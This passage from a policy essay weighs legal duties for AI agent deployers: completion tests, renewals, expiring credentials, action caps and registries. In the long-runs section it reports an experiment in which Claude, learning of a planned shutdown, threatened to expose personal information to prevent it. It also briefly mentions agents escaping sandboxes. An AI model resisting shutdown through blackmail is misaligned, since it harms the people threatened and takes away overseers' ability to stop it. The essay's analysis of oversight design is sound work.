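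In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) proposed a stronger version for national emergencies, which would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Congress would also have to approve each renewal. This would change who decides and what happens if nobody acts. A company could similarly give the renewal decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agent, such as its compliance officer. Sending every renewal to a public authority would cost far more, and wiretap extensions suggest that outside approval can become routine too.

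### A reason that differs from the last one

A law could also bar any renewal that repeated the previous reason. That would have ruled out the Iran notices of 2025 and 2026, at least as written. The gym would also have to explain why it needed a second run when the first had already brought back 20 members.

*Kücük* is the best argument against forbidding deployers to give the same reason for each renewal. An employer that needs cover for absent staff has the same honest reason every time, as does a company that pays wages every month. The rule would push honest deployers to invent differences, while dishonest ones could easily comply by having a language model reword the reason in seconds.

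Requiring a new fact for each renewal would be better than requiring a new reason. The deployer would have to cite, with evidence, something that happened after the last approval, such as a named employee going on leave or a new batch of customers leaving. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, recommends something similar for national emergencies, where each renewal would come with a report on the circumstances, the expected duration and the actions taken over the past year.

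For the gym, the report might show that the first three runs brought back 20, 11 and 4 members. The approver could then see that the list was running out, which no statement of purpose would have revealed. However, almost any business can find a new fact to report every month, and a report helps only if the approver is willing to refuse.

### Clearing memory and credentials

The last option is to make each run start afresh. The deployer would delete the agent's working notes, withdraw its logins and issue new ones. The next agent would then no longer inherit its predecessor's plans and access by default.

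Clearing the notes may have less effect than expected, because much of the agent's information is stored elsewhere. The gym's database shows who received which offer, and the sent folder contains every letter. A new run with access to both could reconstruct most of the old plan in minutes. If that access were also blocked, the agent would have no record that a former member had asked the gym to stop writing, so the list of people not to contact has to be kept through every renewal.

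Credentials are easier to clear, since a new login works as well as an old one. But withdrawing the old login achieves little if the harness issues a new one every morning without anyone's approval. The person who approves a renewal should also authorise a new login that expires when the approved period ends. If nobody renews in time, the agent loses its access that day, even if nobody notices.

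## Whether every deployment should be covered

A chain of gyms could easily cope with expiring logins and signed renewals. But a rule for every deployment would also apply to someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table. The argument for going that far has four premises:

1. An agent without a declared end carries more risk than the same agent with one.
2. Requiring a declared end removes much of the extra risk.
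3. Deployers won't declare an end unless the law makes them.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the cost of complying.

Even if all four premises are true of agents on average, a legislator could exempt any kind of deployment for which one of them is false. Supporters of a universal duty therefore have to show that the premises hold for every kind of deployment, or that exemptions would do more harm than good.

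Exemptions can do harm because people disagree about who qualifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act and couldn't settle on a category for nearly 40% of them. The study dates from 2023, before the Act was final, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 remove some of the doubt. Still, a universal rule would give deployers much less room to dispute whether it applies to them.

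### Long runs and open-ended goals

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that extreme risks such as human extinction might grow simply because an agent works for longer without supervision. Developers can remove obviously dangerous actions from those an agent may take, and a few harmless actions in a row are seldom much worse than one. But an agent with ten possible actions can combine them into a million sequences of six and a trillion sequences of twelve, and nobody can check them all. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous, but argues that more dangerous sequences become available as the permitted length grows.

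Osogami would therefore let agents take *T* actions in a row only once experience shows that sequences of *T* − 1 actions are very safe. An agent that needed more could continue only under careful human supervision. A regulator could enforce this by counting actions, whereas a completion test works only if somebody can observe the result. Getting enough evidence would be difficult. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, a regulator would need to see about 30,000 runs without a disaster. A one-in-10,000 risk of human extinction would still be far too high.

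Osogami's argument supports a cap on actions more than a completion test. It implies that an agent that takes 5,000 actions to finish a well-defined job is more worrying than one with a vague goal that stops after 50. A completion test shortens a run only if the agent finishes before it reaches the cap.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe separate evidence that open-ended goals add risk. In an experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's e-mails. Claude read that the company's leaders planned to shut it down and reasoned that it couldn't pursue its goal offline. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. An agent that had finished its job wouldn't have had this reason to resist, but an agent halfway through a job with a clear end would have. The experiment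 used a 2025 model in an invented setting, so it is weak evidence about how often deployed agents behave this way.

### Harm before the job is done

The main objection to the second premise is that an agent can cause harm within minutes, before any completion test applies. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Zittrain and colleagues discuss it as a possible case of trading programs reacting to one another in ways their designers hadn't foreseen, though they note that the investigations were somewhat equivocal. A completion test would have done little to prevent such a crash. A program told to sell 50,000 shares passes its test once it has sold them all, and by then it has driven the price down. A cap on actions would work better, because a program that sends 100 orders a second reaches a cap of 1,000 in ten seconds.

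Zittrain also describes a slower failure involving two booksellers on Amazon. Each day, one seller's software apparently set its price at 99% of the other's, and the other's set its price about 30% above the first. Both prices rose by a factor of about 0.99 × 1.3 ≈ 1.29 a day, until a used book was on sale for roughly $2.4 million. Starting from $20, that would take about 46 days. "Stop when the book sells" would have been a good completion test, but it would not have stopped the software, because nobody was going to buy the book. A 30-day time limit would have stopped it at around $39,000, and a price ceiling of $100 within about a week.

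Mistakes of this kind are common with agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents often cause it through disloyalty. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine for Anthropic and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic later improved the system, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An end date and a spending cap would have limited how long these mistakes went on and how much they cost.

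A completion test can remove only the risk after the job is done. The earlier flight agent finished its job in the fourth minute of a thirty-minute run, so stopping it at the end of that minute would remove 87% of the risk (26/30), assuming every minute is equally risky. For an agent that monitors a server all year, the test removes no risk. The second premise is therefore most plausible for agents that people forget about or that keep working on a finished job.

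### Reasons to stop without a law

Deployers usually pay for the computing, so they already have a reason to end runs. They can also do what Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* recommends and give every task its own copy of the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with only the files and tools the task needs. If the result is no good, the user deletes that copy and tries again. An employer can't do this with staff, who need access to many things over a working week.

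If every deployer worked this way, the rule would add little beyond a written test. But a reader commenting under the article objects that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it. The OpenAI agent that set off the Hugging Face hack makes this objection hard to dismiss.

Computing costs also give deployers little incentive to stop a cheap agent. If an agent costs $1 a day and brings in one extra sale a year with a $500 profit, the deployer makes more money by leaving it on. A deployer that pays a flat monthly fee saves nothing by ending a run early. The deployer's calculation also leaves out the burden on everyone who receives unwanted messages from the agent.

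Competition can push companies further towards continuous operation. A 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that organisations might have to cut back on human checks "or risk being outcompeted". Understanding AI replies that banks, hospitals and carmakers already accept slow procedures because serious mistakes are so damaging to them. Building a factory takes months, so a week spent reviewing the plans hardly matters.

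That reply works well for factories but poorly for online pricing. A shop whose pricing agent stops at six in the evening may lose sales overnight to a rival whose agent keeps working. If the law made both shops stop, neither would lose business to the other. The third premise is therefore strongest for agents that are cheap to run and for markets that never close, and weakest for expensive jobs with a clear result, where the deployer already has strong reason to stop.

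### Compliance for 5,000 runs a day

Suppose a travel company starts 5,000 short runs a day, mostly to book rooms and answer questions. If an employee spent ten minutes writing a completion test for each run, the company would need about 104 people doing nothing else. Alternatively, it could write one template for each class of runs and have the harness fill in the details. A room-booking template might say:

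*The job is finished when the calendar holds a confirmed booking for at least [number] people on [date] at a total price below [amount]. The run ends after 30 minutes or 200 tool calls in any case.*

The harness would take the number, date and amount from the customer's request and fix them before the run starts. It would then store the required record under the run's number. With some invented but plausible figures, the yearly cost would be roughly as follows:

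| Task | Assumption | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing templates | 20 templates, 4 hours each | 80 |
| Revising them | 4 revisions of each, 2 hours per revision | 160 |
| Reviewing runs | 25 runs a day, 6 minutes each | 913 |
| Total | | 1,153 |

This is about two-thirds of a full-time job. At £40 an hour it would cost around £46,000 a year, or 2.5 pence per run, compared with £6.67 per run for tests written by hand. Automated checking might add only $12.50 a day, based on the extra cost that Liu measured for certificates, a quarter of a US cent per run.

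The cost per run is much higher for a small deployer. A shop that uses an agent three times a week and spends four hours on a template would pay about £1 per run in the first year. Agent software suppliers could reduce this cost by including standard templates.

A template should cover only runs with the same tools, limits and kind of result, and everyone who applies its test should get the same answer. "The customer's request has been met" would cover all 5,000 runs, but a verifier couldn't use it to determine whether a run was complete. Deployers would be tempted to write such templates, since one broad template takes less work to write than twenty precise ones.

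Regulators couldn't read every template companies filed, so they would have to accept most of them unread and inspect a sample. If 10,000 companies each filed twenty templates and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take about 100,000 hours, a year's work for nearly sixty full-time staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and that a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority that would enforce the whole AI Act.

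For large deployers with repetitive work, the burden of compliance seems small enough that even a modest reduction in risk would justify it. The fourth premise is doubtful for households, very small firms, and jobs that nobody can describe in advance.

### Three scopes and three agents

Legislators could apply the duty to every deployment, or only to those above some level of risk, duration or access. They could also give every agent a default end date and leave completion tests optional. These options have different effects on an assistant that handles a person's e-mail and shopping, an agent that trades shares for an investment firm, and one that monitors patients' heart rates on a hospital ward.

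| Scope | Personal assistant | Trading agent | Hospital monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployment | A test for each errand, mostly written by the supplier | Suits a single order but not a continuing strategy | Suits one patient's stay but not the whole ward |
| Only above a level of risk, duration or access | Covered if it can spend money | Covered by access, but may escape a duration rule | Covered by risk, though its job has no natural end |
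| Default end date, tests optional | The user renews it every few months | It expires when the market closes | Someone else must take over before it stops |

If every deployment needed a completion test, suppliers of personal assistants would have to provide one and ask users to approve it, because most users would never write their own. Users would probably approve anything. A writer for Understanding AI tested Claude Code, a programming agent that asked permission before running risky commands. The writer often didn't understand the requests and soon gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

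An order to sell 50,000 shares by Friday at an average of at least £4 has a clear test for completion, but a strategy of buying whenever prices dip does not. For that strategy, the firm could treat each trading day as a run and check at the close that no orders are still open. The hospital ward will always need monitoring, but a run there could cover one patient and end when that patient leaves.

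A law that covers only some deployments needs a trigger that deployers can't easily manipulate. Duration is a poor one, since a trading run may last two seconds and a deployer can split longer work into short runs. Risk is better, but under the EU's AI Act a system's risk classification depends partly on the use its provider intends. A risk-based trigger would also cover agents like the hospital monitor, for which a completion test is least useful and a sudden stop is most dangerous. Kolt notes that ending an agent in a high-stakes setting may be costly or impractical.

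An agent's access is easier to establish, because the deployer has to issue a login or key before the agent can make payments, place orders or control equipment. A law could require completion tests for agents with such access whenever their job has an end. Such a law would cover an assistant when it shops but not when it summarises the news.

A default end date would be the least demanding requirement for deployers. Each agent would lose its access on a fixed date unless a person renewed it, so agents that people had forgotten would be cut off. But the date would not stop a trading agent from losing millions in its first minute, and an agent that finished its task early could keep running until the date arrived.

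Stopping an agent on its end date can also cause harm if its work is unfinished. A trading agent often holds two positions that hedge each other, and if it expires after selling only one, the firm could lose heavily. The hospital monitor must never stop overnight because a manager missed an e-mail. For such agents, the end date should trigger a handover like the one for a data centre's cooling system.

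Of the three scopes, only the default end date works for all three agents without much difficulty. Also requiring completion tests for agents with wide access and finite jobs would cover the cases where a test helps most, and the deployers of those agents could manage the added burden.

### What legal scholars propose

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies the law of agency, the rules for people who act on another's behalf, to AI agents. One of Kolt's examples is an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. This goal has a threshold and a rough deadline. Kolt asks what such an agent may do, whether it must consult its user, how anyone can monitor it and who pays for harm.

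In American common law, an agent's authority can end when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal, the person it acts for, would no longer agree to the action. This is the closest Kolt's article comes to a completion rule, but it leaves the decision to the agent. Kolt calls for better records of what agents do, liability when they cause harm, and agents that serve a wider range of interests, but doesn't propose completion criteria.

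Liability could still encourage deployers to end runs. Kolt cites a rule that makes principals liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. If courts applied a similar rule to AI, a deployer who kept an agent running for months after it finished its job might be liable for negligently retaining it.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and, following British law on self-driving vehicles, moves liability from users to developers as autonomy rises. This might give deployers less reason to switch off an agent, because they would no longer pay for its mistakes. The brief recommends logging, insurance and standards of care, but no duty to say when a job is finished.

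Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the EU's AI Act deals with agents' performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They find that providers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight, but deployers have no clear duty to put most of those oversight measures into practice. They recommend better monitoring after deployment and more resources for regulators, but don't propose completion criteria.

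Two of their criticisms still matter for such criteria. They argue that an emergency kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. A completion test is easier to specify because it describes one success rather than every possible failure. But they also observe that many tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, have no clear standard of correctness. A test could confirm that all 300 applicants had received a decision without showing that any decision was fair.

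*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating how strongly a system behaves like an agent, measured by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals. The proposed method would read these properties from the model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders", which Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested. Regulators could then require tests, set limits for each industry and impose an absolute ceiling, and insurers could charge more for riskier agents.

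Boddy and Joseph don't discuss completion criteria either. Turning down persistence would make an agent give up sooner when it meets obstacles, but wouldn't help it recognize when it had succeeded. They say agents in critical infrastructure might need high persistence for reliability, which again suggests treating the hospital monitor differently from the assistant.

The proposal closest to the duty to declare comes from Osogami, who is not a lawyer. Deployers or developers would file a list of the actions an agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may carry out alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limits would vary by type of agent. The filing would not include a completion test, but a regulator could add one as a fourth item.

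*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes the stricter position stated in its title. A declared end wouldn't satisfy it, because an agent can be fully autonomous until it stops.

### Private computers and foreign deployers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computer. They can remove the step cap from the harness, and an inspector would have no bills from a model provider to compare with the log. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that "self-sovereign" AI agents are inevitable and that no regulation, including a ban on open-source models, will solve the problem.

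A law can still be useful if some people evade it. Most companies have assets to lose and would comply even when they run their own models. An agent on a private computer also can't do much in the world without other people's services, such as a bank, an e-mail provider or a shop's website. Those services could refuse agents that don't identify themselves.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including ways to attribute an agent's actions to a person or company. AI Frontiers describes a registry that would link each agent to a responsible person through a pseudonym, like a car's number plate. The designers wanted it to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, so it could cover both the travel company's short runs and a standing job.

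If the identifier carried an expiry date, a bank could refuse a payment from an expired agent without knowing anything about the computer it runs on. But the bank couldn't tell whether the agent had finished its job, so this kind of enforcement suits a default end date much better than a completion test.

Deployers would need a reason to register. Zittrain suggests capping their liability if their agents carry a label, and expects businesses to be suspicious of agents without one, for instance when an order comes in for a thousand pizzas. Platforms can also set conditions by contract. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* reports that after Meta acquired Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it introduced terms that make users personally responsible for what their agents do. The main gap is an agent that uses its owner's browser and login, because to a bank,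 for example, it looks like the owner.

A completion duty could also cover deployers abroad. The EU's AI Act already applies to providers outside the Union that sell there and to systems whose output people use there. Under the same approach, the duty would cover a company in Singapore whose agent writes to customers in Lyon. Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no property in Europe, and even within the Union the Commission depends on national authorities for physical enforcement.

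According to Gardhouse and colleagues, authorities can also, under certain conditions, ask online intermediaries to restrict access to the interfaces through which people reach an AI system. That would work against a foreign company that rents out agents over the internet. It would be less effective against a company that runs its own agent in its own country and only sends e-mails to Lyon. In that case, the authorities would have to ask e-mail providers to block the messages.
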